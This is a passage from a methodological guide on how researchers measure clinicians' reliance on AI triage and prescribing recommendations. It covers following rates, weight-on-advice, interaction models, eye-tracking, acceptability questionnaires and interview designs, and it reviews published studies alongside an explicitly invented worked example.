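A service can track **agreement** every day because measuring it requires neither the clinician's first decision nor a correct answer. But 68 of the 84 matches here would have happened without the tool. **Switching** excludes those matches but still counts good and bad changes together.

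The two **following rates** separate right recommendations from wrong ones but still include the coincidences, so r and w differ by 18 points here even though the clinicians switched half the time whether the tool was right or wrong.

**Relative AI reliance** and **relative self-reliance**, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, show this directly but use few of the decisions. Only 12 of the 100 referrals count towards relative self-reliance, and a clinician who sees six wrong recommendations might contribute three or four decisions. One study that *Explain To Decide* (2023) reviews found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, which suggests that they did little to help people resist wrong advice.

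*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts 13 studies that measured over-reliance and eight that measured under-reliance. Published figures can be hard to compare because researchers use the same name for different calculations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates over-reliance only from cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. That gives 50% in the example, while dividing by all wrong recommendations gives 70%. A trial report should therefore state the denominator. In an AI-first trial, r and w are the only correctness-based rates available. A human-first trial should also report the two relative measures.

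Clinicians can also respond to advice by asking a colleague, and researchers need to decide beforehand how to count that. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen showing drug doses for sepsis recommended by an invented AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, all with explanations. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract compares the same 29% with 92% for unsafe recommendations, but the 92% also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. Doctors asked for one in 36% of the safe cases too, so counting those requests only for unsafe recommendations exaggerates the difference.

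### The size and direction of triage errors

Following rates do not show which patients wait too long. For that, researchers compare the final category with the panel's. If Emergency is 1 and Routine is 5, then:

deviation = final category − reference category

A positive deviation means under-triage and a negative one means over-triage. The panel chose Urgent (3) for Mrs Tranter, so choosing Semi-Urgent is a deviation of +1 and choosing Routine is +2. If the panel accepted a range of categories, the deviation is measured from the nearest acceptable one.

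The under-triage rate is the share of referrals with a positive deviation. Its denominator should exclude referrals whose correct category is Routine, because clinicians cannot under-triage them. The denominator of the over-triage rate should likewise exclude referrals whose correct category is Emergency.

Averaging the deviations can mislead, because a patient placed two categories too low and another placed two too high average to zero. Dropping the signs avoids this but hides the direction of each error, and so who was harmed. The steps between categories are also unequal. Moving from Emergency to Hyper-Urgent adds six days to the maximum wait and moving from Semi-Urgent to Routine adds nine months, yet the six-day delay may be more dangerous. A table that counts the deviations of each size, with and without explanations, avoids treating the steps as equal.

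### Weight-on-advice

Some tools recommend a number, such as the probability that a patient has inflammatory arthritis. **Weight-on-advice** measures how far the clinician moves towards it:

weight-on-advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A rheumatologist who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of a possible 30 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.33. This is close to the mean of 0.3 typically reported in experiments on advice, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024).

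The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. A clinician who starts at 70%, sees 70% and stays there may have trusted the advice or ignored it. The 2012 study *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33% of its answers for this reason. The share of excluded answers will be larger on a coarse scale, such as units of blood or five urgency categories. With categories, there is also a problem when the first decision is one category from the recommendation, because the weight can then only be 0 or 1 unless the clinician moves away from the recommendation or past it.

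When a clinician's first estimate is close to the advice, the weight can be absurd. A clinician who moves from 69% to 75% after advice of 70% gets a weight of 6, enough to distort the average of a small trial. Researchers therefore usually reduce values above 1 to 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016) reports that people overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases in the literature, and argues that nobody has reason to give advice more than full weight.

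Movement away from the advice gives a negative value, which researchers often set to 0. A clinician put off by a poor explanation then looks the same as one who ignored the advice. Using absolute differences, as the sleep study did, is worse, because someone who goes from 40% to 30% after advice of 70% scores 0.33, the same as the rheumatologist who moved towards the advice. Researchers should keep the signs until the last step and report how many values they cut off at each end.

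*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handled near-ties in two ways. One was to leave out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate, and to check whether other thresholds changed the result. The other was to fit a single weight to all rounds by least squares. Without limits on its range, that weight is:

w* = Σ (advice − first)(final − first) / Σ (advice − first)²

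Each round counts in proportion to the square of its gap, so a near-tie has almost no influence.

An average can also hide differences between clinicians. A mean of 0.5 could come from clinicians who all moved halfway to the advice, or from a group in which half ignored it and half adopted it completely. A report should give the shares of clinicians at 0, at 1 and in between.

The most serious limitation of weight-on-advice is that its formula does not include the correct answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes both weight-on-advice and switching as descriptions of reliance, and treats appropriate reliance as harder to measure. In the simulated ward, doctors stopped unsafe recommendations almost three times as often as safe ones, but weight-on-advice did not differ significantly between the two. The same weight can also have very different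 consequences. The unsafe doses were extreme, so moving a small fraction of the way towards them changed the dose a lot. On average, doctors shifted the dose of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice.

### What a trial of blood orders showed

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients about to have surgery, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP display, or with SHAP and a written clinical interpretation. Clinicians worked through six vignettes with each format, in a counterbalanced order. Acceptance, measured as weight-on-advice, averaged about 0.50 for the advice alone, 0.61 with SHAP and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical text.

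| Clinicians | Advice only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Other departments | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.368 |

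The P values are from tests of whether the three formats differ within each row. Faculty, the most senior group, gave the bare advice the least weight, and their weighting varied the most across formats.

This is good evidence that explanations can change what clinicians order, and that their wording matters as well as the information they give about the model. It does not show that the orders improved. Suppose a patient needs two units of blood, the surgeon plans to order two, and the tool wrongly suggests six. At a weight of 0.50 the surgeon orders four units, and at 0.73 about five. If the patient had needed six, the same changes would have improved the order. Reporting the weight separately for right and wrong advice would distinguish these cases. So would reporting the change in error, which is the final order's distance from the correct amount minus the planned order's distance from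 it.

The design also doesn't show why the clinical text worked. Clinicians may have used its content, or any fluent medical paragraph might have had the same effect. A placebo paragraph would have distinguished these possibilities. Scores for trust, satisfaction and usability rose along with acceptance, but we would expect that whether the explanation was useful or merely persuasive.

### One model for the main analysis

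For a triage trial, the main analysis should estimate the explanation's effect on right and wrong recommendations together. A mixed logistic model does this. It predicts the log-odds that a clinician follows a recommendation, where the odds are the probability of following divided by the probability of not following:

log-odds(follow) = β₀ + β₁·explanation + β₂·wrong + β₃·(explanation × wrong) + clinician + case

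"Explanation" is 1 if the clinician sees one and 0 otherwise, and "wrong" is 1 if the recommendation is wrong. Suppose clinicians without explanations follow 80% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and clinicians with explanations follow 85% and 40%. Ignoring the clinician and case terms for the moment, the coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Value | In words |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 1.39 | Without an explanation, the odds of following a right recommendation are 4 to 1 (80%). |
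| β₁ | 0.35 | The explanation multiplies the odds of following a right recommendation by 1.42 (80% to 85%). |
| β₂ | −0.98 | Without an explanation, the odds are 0.38 times as high for a wrong recommendation as for a right one (60% against 80%). |
| β₃ | −1.16 | The explanation's multiplier for wrong recommendations is 0.31 times its multiplier for right ones. |

The explanation multiplies the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 0.44 (1.42 × 0.31), lowering the rate from 60% to 40%.

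The interaction, β₃, is the coefficient of interest because only it distinguishes a useful explanation from a merely persuasive one. If an explanation multiplies the odds of following all recommendations equally, β₁ is positive and β₃ is zero. If it helps clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones, β₃ is negative. With this coding, β₁ is the explanation's effect on right recommendations only, though readers often take it for the overall effect.

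The percentages can move unequally even when β₃ is zero. If clinicians follow 90% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, an explanation that doubles all the odds raises the rates to 95% and 67%, so over-reliance increases by 17 points. A trial report should therefore include the four predicted rates. In a probit model, which replaces the log-odds with the bell-curve scale of signal detection, β₃ is exactly the fall in d′, the measure that Berger and colleagues use for telling good advice from bad. A negative β₃ means that d′ has risen.

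The clinician and case terms are random effects. The clinician term allows some clinicians to be more inclined than others to follow the tool, and the case term allows some recommendations to be more likely than others to be followed. The model should also let the explanation's effect vary between cases and the effect of a recommendation being wrong vary between clinicians, because some clinicians are better at spotting errors. If only a few recommendations are wrong, software may fail to fit the full model, so researchers should specify a simpler one in advance.

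### Pre-registration and non-significant results

Researchers can easily pick a favourable result with the measures in this section, because they can choose among six rates, several rules for cutting off weight-on-advice, and different ways to count a request for a second opinion. Pre-registration means publishing those choices before collecting data. For a triage trial, the plan should name the interaction as the primary test, define "followed" and "wrong", list the exclusions, and state the smallest change in w that would matter to the service.

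Researchers need that last figure to interpret a result that is not significant. Suppose explanations reduce w by four points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 12. This result is compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm. If the service had decided that changes under ten points were unimportant, researchers could claim that explanations made no important difference only if the whole interval lay between −10 and +10. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning, usually with a 90% interval.

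Comparing P values from separate tests can also mislead. In the 2024 experiment *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians recommended a confirmatory test for 30% of negative cases when they used the Centor score, an established checklist. With an AI, the figure was 51% when the explanation listed the contribution of each feature and 40% when it showed similar examples. Only the 51% figure differed significantly from the checklist's. A direct comparison of the AI's displays found no significant difference between them (P = 0.39), so the results do not show that only one kind of explanation changed behaviour. Similarly, in the blood-product trial, fellows' weight on advice rose by 0.16 and residents' by 0.22, and the different P values do not show that explanations work for only one of these groups.

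An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found no significant average gain when sonographers received explanations, but some sonographers did worse with them. If each clinician works both with and without explanations, a statistical model can estimate how much the effect varies between clinicians.

### Time, clicks and gaze

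Process measures record what clinicians do while making a decision. They can help show why an explanation worked or failed, but each can be interpreted in several ways.

Decision time is the simplest measure. Researchers should time clinicians from when the recommendation appears until they submit the decision, and compare times separately for right and wrong recommendations. An explanation that slows clinicians only when the tool is wrong may be prompting them to check, while extra time on every referral may just be time spent reading the explanation.

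Researchers can measure how often clinicians open the explanation if seeing it requires a click. If clinicians open only one explanation in five, a small effect on decisions is unsurprising. Researchers should still compare everyone who could open the explanation with everyone who could not. Clinicians who choose to open it may already doubt the recommendation, so comparing them with those who don't would mix the effect of that doubt with the effect of reading the explanation.

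**Interaction logs** record clinicians' actions in finer detail. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system that predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and preterm birth for pregnant women. It plots the patient's risk over time, ranks the factors behind it and adds a summary from a language model. Sixteen Chinese clinicians each assessed five cases with AICare and five with a plain display of the same records. The researchers counted interactions from screen recordings of 12 of the clinicians.

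| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Points inspected on the risk curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Moves between past trend and current status | 1.69 | 0.40 |
| Paging through the factor list | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per case, with AICare | 132 | 75 |
| Seconds per case, without AICare | 114 | 111 |

All three differences in interaction were significant, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians were testing the AI's logic while juniors used its display to organise their own analysis. The recordings show that seniors inspected more, but not why. Several clinicians called the risk chart messy or overwhelming, so some of the movement may have been clinicians looking for information. Only three of the 12 clinicians were juniors, and the changes in time were not significant for either group.

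It is unclear whether the checking led to better decisions. Among eight clinicians with usable accuracy data, seniors rose from 56% without AICare to 80% with it, and juniors fell from 73% to 60%, but neither change was significant. The model itself was right on 80% of the ten cases, so seniors did no better than they would have by accepting every prediction. The split between seniors and juniors is also doubtful, because the paper defines juniors as having five years' experience or less and counts three among these eight, but its list of participants shows only one. The comparison display had no AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the prediction.

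**Gaze** shows whether clinicians look back at the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 participants, from medical students to attending physicians, to look for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays. The AI was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to check. When the AI was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3.

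The analysis used the same interaction as the model above, with a count of eye movements as the outcome. Han and colleagues coded wrong advice as the reference, so their explanation coefficient of 0.311 applies to wrong advice. Adding the interaction of −0.155 gives 0.156 for right advice. Because these coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, they mean that the card increased back-and-forth looking by about 36% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. One would hope for a larger increase when the AI was wrong, but the share of time spent on the X-ray did not change, which suggests that people mostly took longer overall.

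The extra looking did not clearly lead to better decisions. People with the card rejected 57% of wrong recommendations and people without it rejected 51%, a difference of about nine decisions out of 168 in each group, which could easily be chance. Han and colleagues report that fewer people with the card accepted wrong advice without checking (31% against 37.5%), but they counted opening the card as a check, and only one group had a card. A process measure is fair only if both groups can perform the action. In referral triage, a fair measure would be whether clinicians return to the GP's letter after reading the recommendation, which they can do with or without an explanation.

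Gaze data from the simulated intensive-care ward are less encouraging. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could record. These doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Each of the four explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

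The study by Nagendran and colleagues does not show that doctors ignore explanations when they sense danger. The researchers say they had too few participants to detect a difference. They also showed identical explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the explanations could not have revealed which doses were dangerous. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, similarly found no correlation between such ratings and the explanations' influence on prescriptions.

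## Measuring acceptability and finding out why clinicians acted as they did

Doctors' ratings of usefulness did not match their behaviour in either of the intensive-care studies, so researchers can't use ratings to predict how an explanation will change what clinicians do. Researchers still need to measure acceptability, because an explanation that improves triage in a trial won't help patients if clinicians find it tiresome and turn it off. They also need to find out why clinicians acted as they did, usually by asking clinicians or watching them work.

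### What acceptability questionnaires cover

*Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (2017) introduced the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability, which divides acceptability into seven parts. The table gives a possible question about each part for clinicians who have read rationales like the one for Mrs Tranter.

| Part | Meaning | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How a person feels about taking part | Did you like having a written rationale? |
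| Burden | The effort it takes | How much effort did it take to read the rationales? |
| Perceived effectiveness | Whether it seems to achieve its purpose | Did the rationales help you choose the right category? |
| Ethicality | Fit with the person's values | Is it fair to patients to triage them this way? |
| Intervention coherence | Whether the person understands how it works | Is it clear to you how a rationale should help? |
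| Opportunity costs | What the person has to give up | Did reading the rationales take time from other work? |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in being able to do what it requires | How confident are you that you can check a rationale against the letter? |

The framework excludes intention to use the intervention because its designers expect acceptability to predict intention, and the prediction would be circular if one contained the other. They also separate acceptability from satisfaction, since people can be satisfied only with something they have tried but can judge beforehand whether it sounds acceptable. Opinions before and after use may differ, and a clinician struggling with a new screen this week may still expect to find it acceptable next month.

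*Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions* (2022) turned the framework into a short questionnaire with one question for each part and another on overall acceptability. The overall question is necessary because nobody knows how much weight each part should carry. Twenty people answered a version about COVID-19 vaccination while thinking aloud. None had trouble with the questions on feelings, burden, effectiveness, opportunity costs or overall acceptability. But five of the ten who had already been vaccinated questioned the wording of the question about moral consequences, and a few people had trouble with the ones on coherence and self-efficacy. Researchers planning a triage trial should test those questions on a few clinicians first.

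Researchers often use the framework loosely. *Application of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability in healthcare interventions* (Ghiglieri, McCullough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 165 completed or planned studies. In 40% of them, mostly trial registrations, the researchers did not specify which parts of the framework they would measure, and 70% measured acceptability only after the intervention. Asking the same questions before and after a triage experiment adds a few minutes and shows whether using the tool changed clinicians' opinions.

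Each question also has to be clearly about either the explanation or the whole tool. Clinicians who saw only recommendations can't say how much effort the explanations took, so to compare the groups, researchers can ask everyone how much effort it took to triage with the tool.

### Usability, intention and trust

Several older scales and models cover some of the same topics. The **System Usability Scale** has ten statements about whether a system is easy to use, and converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. The **NASA Task Load Index** measures how demanding a task felt. The **technology acceptance model** (TAM) links people's intention to use a technology to how useful and how easy to use they think it is. A broader model, the **unified theory of acceptance and use of technology** (UTAUT), adds social pressure, such as a clinical director expecting clinicians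 to use a triage tool, and practical support, such as training.

Trust has no such standard measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI models, and found that 31 measured trust. Twenty used closed questions such as rating scales, and three used only open questions. In six, trust came up in interviews although the researchers had not explicitly asked about it. In one of the studies with open questions, participants talked about trusting AI in general rather than the system they were evaluating.

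The reviewers ignored researchers' names for their measures and, where the questions were available, read each one to decide what it measured. This was sensible because a paper could use either "the tool is good at triage" or "I would follow the tool without rereading the letter" as a measure of trust, yet a careful clinician could agree with the first and disagree with the second. Reports should therefore print the exact questions.

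Thirty-three studies measured understanding, but 17 of them relied on people's own reports of how well they understood, and only two tested people with a questionnaire. Two of the 82 studies measured reliance, which the review defines as willingness to hand control of the task to the machine.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a review which argues that trust in AI should be appropriate rather than as high as possible, so a high trust score is not necessarily a good result. A trial can get closer to measuring appropriate trust by asking clinicians, after each recommendation, how likely it is to be right. If their estimates average 80% for right recommendations and 78% for wrong ones, they trust the tool but can hardly tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

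### Eighty-six doctors and four kinds of advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* directly compared doctors' opinions with their behaviour. In this 2023 experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors set hourly doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 on-screen cases, the first four for practice. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, and different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they set.

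| Condition | What doctors saw besides the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | – | – |
| Peers | Doses other doctors had given to similar patients | 70 (P = 0.872) | 0.04 (P = 0.201) |
| AI | Recommended doses | 90 (P = 0.002) | 0.05 (P = 0.010) |
| AI with explanation | Recommended doses and five ranked factors | 85 (P = 0.007) | 0.05 (P = 0.002) |

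The shift is the distance from the baseline dose in either direction. Chance differences between doctors also add to it, so a condition with no influence would still produce a shift above zero. A shift of 70 ml an hour in the peer condition can therefore be far from statistically significant.

The AI's recommendations changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no detectable further effect. The explanation also made little difference to speed. Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the recommendation alone and 83 with the explanation, the same as with no advice.

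The explanation was weak, though. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. That helps to show why the AI put the patient in the group, but not why people in the group should receive those doses. Several doctors commented that the factors did not seem physiologically plausible. A better explanation might have influenced doctors more, but the experiment couldn't have shown whether that influence was good or bad, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

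Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and consultants 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how close a doctor's doses came to the AI's when an explanation was present. Enthusiasm for AI, which the researchers had measured beforehand with four questions, did not correlate with it either. The correlations for enthusiasm were below 0.08 in size for both drugs, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

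Across the whole group, doctors rated the explanations poorly, which matched the small effect the explanations had. But the ratings didn't predict which doctors would follow the AI. This could be because a doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway counts as following it closely, however useless they found the explanation. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to use ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour, but it doesn't prove that doctors are unaware of what influences them.

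A later eye-tracking study by the same team, Nagendran and colleagues, supports this. Its 19 doctors rated the explanations much more highly, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, except for a display of similar past cases, which scored only 1.4. Yet this display drew the most attention for its size, about six times what chance would predict, compared with about three times for the ranked factors. Perhaps the doctors disliked it because it took so long to understand. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a moderate correlation between ratings and attention.

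Behaviour can't stand in for acceptability, even though opinions and behaviour sometimes change together, as they did in the trial of blood orders. *Acceptability of healthcare interventions* examined 43 reviews, 23 of which inferred acceptability from behaviour such as dropping out, but patients also drop out because they have recovered. Similarly, a clinician may stop opening explanations because they are annoying, or because after a hundred referrals the clinician knows what they will contain.

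### Interviews and vignettes in one study

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), from Imperial College London, is a good model for a study that collects opinions and decisions from the same people. It tested a tool that advises whether a hospital patient can switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Forty-two clinicians from 23 UK hospitals took part between April and August 2024, in three steps:

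1. In an interview, they described how they prescribe antibiotics and what they thought of AI.
2. They decided whether to switch the patient's antibiotics in each of 12 vignettes. Two groups of clinicians saw the AI's advice and explanations on different vignettes and had only the usual information on the rest.
3. They completed the System Usability Scale and a questionnaire derived from TAM.

Interviewees were enthusiastic about AI, provided that it came with evidence and was easy to use. The usability score was 72.3 out of 100, which the researchers class as good. Perceived usefulness averaged 3.6 out of 5, ease of use 3.8 and self-efficacy 4.1.

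The tool affected decisions less than these ratings might suggest. Many decisions were much the same with and without it, as was the time taken, and clinicians could recognise and ignore incorrect advice. Where decisions differed, the tool made clinicians more cautious. Their odds of switching the patient to oral antibiotics were about an eighth of the odds without the tool (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50).

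Clinicians used the explanations only 9% of the time they were available. If each clinician had the tool for half the vignettes, that is about 23 uses in 252 opportunities. The researchers conclude that explanations are likely to play a minor role at the point of care, and that clinical evidence will matter more for trust. A questionnaire about the whole tool would not have shown how rarely clinicians used the explanations, because they can like a tool without reading its explanations.

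The design would need two changes for a trial of triage explanations. It had no group that saw the advice without access to explanations, so it could not measure the effect of explanations on the few occasions when clinicians used them. The interviews also came before the vignettes, too early to ask clinicians why they had left the explanations closed. A second, ten-minute interview at the end would have allowed this.

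### Reasons that decision data cannot supply

Asking clinicians to think aloud can show what they use to judge a recommendation besides its explanation. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina to do this while trying a mock-up that displayed patients' risk of treatment failure. They used familiar clinical indicators to interpret the AI's predictions and stressed that patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessment of risk.

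Triage clinicians who judge recommendations in this way might read an explanation only when the tool disagrees with them. If the tool and the clinician both rated Mrs Tranter's referral as routine, the clinician would not open the explanation and would miss any clue that both were wrong. Researchers can check for this in a human-first trial by comparing how often clinicians open explanations when they agree with the tool and when they disagree.

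Interviews can also show that a clinician rejected a recommendation because they misread it. In *Weighing Costs and Benefits of Delay*, McKenna, Chong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 57 Australian professionals who work in youth mental health and interviewed 15 of them about two prototypes. One prototype estimated the probability that a young person had mild, moderate or complex needs, to help decide what level of care to offer. In the example case, the young person was likely to have either mild or complex needs, with no chance of moderate needs. Several interviewees thought this was a mistake. In a trial, they might have rejected the recommendation, and their decisions would have looked like distrust of AI when the problem was an unfamiliar way of presenting probabilities.

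Most interviewees expected to trust their own judgement if they disagreed with the tool. Three supervisors wanted less experienced staff to use it to recognise their own biases, and tended to treat a disagreement as a reason to reassess the client. An override can therefore mean either that a clinician dismissed the advice or that they reconsidered the case and kept their original view.

Interviewees worried about liability both for ignoring the tool and for overruling it. One thought clinicians should probably be liable if they failed to look at the tool's output, but also imagined an inquest after a clinician had overruled it: "the tool said actually you should have referred and why didn't you?" A clinician who fears an inquest has good reason to accept an Urgent recommendation that seems excessive, since lowering it leaves a record of having overruled a warning. Raising a Routine recommendation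 to Urgent carries no such risk. If fear of blame affects decisions, triage data should show clinicians raising the tool's recommendations more readily than lowering them, even when the tool is equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

McKenna and colleagues did not combine their survey with their interviews. Doing so would have been hard because the two covered different subjects, so the answers to one can't explain the answers to the other. The survey was about AI in youth mental health generally, and 58% of respondents agreed that it would be useful in clinical decisions. The interviews were about two particular prototypes, one of which many interviewees struggled to interpret.

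Clinicians can also say how they expect to use explanations. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The interviewees thought explanations mattered most in complex or unfamiliar situations and for establishing trust in a new tool, and would matter less as staff got used to the tool. None had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so testing their predictions would require a study that follows clinicians for months.

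The researchers also showed the interviewees alerts about patients who were going to deteriorate, each with two explanations that gave different reasons for it. The conflict did not greatly concern the interviewees as long as the alert was accurate. This is reasonable if they know the alert is accurate, as it was in every scenario. In practice clinicians don't know that, and those who aren't troubled by a wrong explanation are unlikely to notice when it is the only sign that a recommendation is wrong.

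**Thinking aloud** captures clinicians' reasons before they forget or revise them, but Nagendran and colleagues warn that talking adds mental work and can change how people approach the task. A clinician who has to justify "Routine" aloud may reread the letter and notice the swollen knuckles. Researchers should therefore hold think-aloud sessions with separate clinicians, or after the main trial, and exclude those decisions when calculating how often clinicians follow the AI's recommendations.

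**Observing meetings** shows how a team uses an explanation, which the final decision doesn't reveal. An observer can note who reads the rationale aloud and whether anyone then goes back to the letter. CHRONOSIG's plan included a patient researcher in this role. Observers should use the same checklist in meetings without explanations, because some teams never go back to the letter even when they have no explanation.

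### What patients want to know

Patients can judge whether AI-assisted triage is acceptable, although they cannot explain a clinician's decision. *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* reports a 90-minute online discussion in September 2024 among 16 people with experience of mental health services as patients or carers. They were mostly positive about CHRONOSIG and hoped it would shorten waits and more quickly identify people who need specialist treatment.

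They also raised concerns. One participant wanted to know which factors the tool had taken into account, and pointed out that the clinician might not know either. Several said that their records were incomplete or scattered among different services. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave this problem hidden, because it shows what the model did with the record but not what the record omits. A few feared that clinicians would rely on the tool and spend less time seeing patients face to face. All the participants agreed that the tool should be used only as part of a consultation.

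That condition is hard to meet in referral triage, which usually happens before anyone at the service has met the patient. Researchers could ask patients specifically about that situation and show them an explanation like the one the clinician would see. The participants came from groups already attached to the project or to a related research centre, and 13 of the 15 who gave their ethnicity were White British, so other patients may be less favourable.

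### Choosing whom to interview

Interviewing clinicians before the trial helps researchers design the explanation and the questionnaire. Interviewing them afterwards is better for finding out why an explanation worked or failed, because researchers can choose interviewees based on their decisions in the trial. Clinicians who volunteer for interviews may be those with the strongest opinions about AI, and their reasons may not apply to the clinicians whose decisions changed.

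In the trial described earlier, each clinician judges 30 referrals, and the tool is wrong about six of them. The researchers could invite four or five clinicians with each of these patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong recommendations followed (of 6) | Right recommendations rejected (of 24) | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 5 or 6 | 0 to 3 | What they read before deciding |
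| Rejects many | 0 to 2 | 10 or more | What made them doubt the tool |
| Tells right from wrong | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | What they noticed in the wrong cases |

Six decisions are too few to classify anyone reliably. A clinician with an even chance of following each wrong recommendation will follow at least five of the six 11% of the time, so among 20 such clinicians, about two would appear to accept nearly everything by chance. Interviewing several people with each pattern reduces the risk of basing a theory on one person. Asking about particular referrals rather than general habits also helps.

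The interview should take place soon after the session, with the letter and the recommendation back on the screen. The interviewer asks how the clinician reached the decision, and brings up the explanation only if the clinician hasn't mentioned it. Interviewers shouldn't know which pattern a clinician showed, or they may press the "over-reliant" ones harder. Clinicians shouldn't learn which recommendations were wrong until the end, because people who know they made a mistake tend to look for an excuse.

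Researchers can use logs to check clinicians' memories. If a clinician says they always read the explanation but the log shows they opened it for four of 30 referrals, their answer reflects what they consider good practice rather than what they did. The researchers should analyse the interviews before they see the trial's main result, so that they don't just pick quotations that fit it. They can then compare the two kinds of evidence in a table, often called a **joint display**, and record where the two agree, conflict or add to each other.

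### When clinicians praise an explanation that misleads them

Suppose a rheumatology service tests written rationales like Mrs Tranter's. Twenty clinicians see recommendations with rationales, 20 see recommendations alone, and all 40 sort the 30 referrals into urgent and routine. Afterwards, the researchers interview 12 of the clinicians who saw rationales. All the results here are invented.

| Question | Numbers (without rationales → with) | Interviews |
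|---|---|---|
| Did decisions change? | Right recommendations followed: 78% → 84%. Wrong ones followed: 50% → 72% | Most say the rationale rarely changed their minds |
| Did clinicians get better at spotting errors? | d′: 0.77 → 0.41 | Ten of the 12 think so, and describe an error they caught |
| What did they check? | Returned to the GP's letter: 61% → 34% of referrals | Those who followed five or six wrong recommendations used the rationale as a summary of the letter |
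| Did it save time? | 95 → 70 seconds per referral | Several mention getting through the list faster |
| Do they want to keep it? | Usefulness with rationales: 4.4 out of 5 | Nearly all do, and two like having a written reason on file |

Over-reliance rose by 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 37 points at a within-clinician correlation of 0.1. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.4% to 72.8%, so it would not have revealed the problem.

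The clinicians were sincere when they praised the rationales. They still caught 28% of the tool's errors, and those are the cases they remember. Nobody had told them about the errors they missed, so the rationales seemed to them to have an excellent record. Their belief that the rationales helped them spot errors therefore can't outweigh the randomised comparison, which is the only part of the study that shows how the rationales affected decisions. The panel's answers show that the rationales made decisions worse when the tool was wrong.

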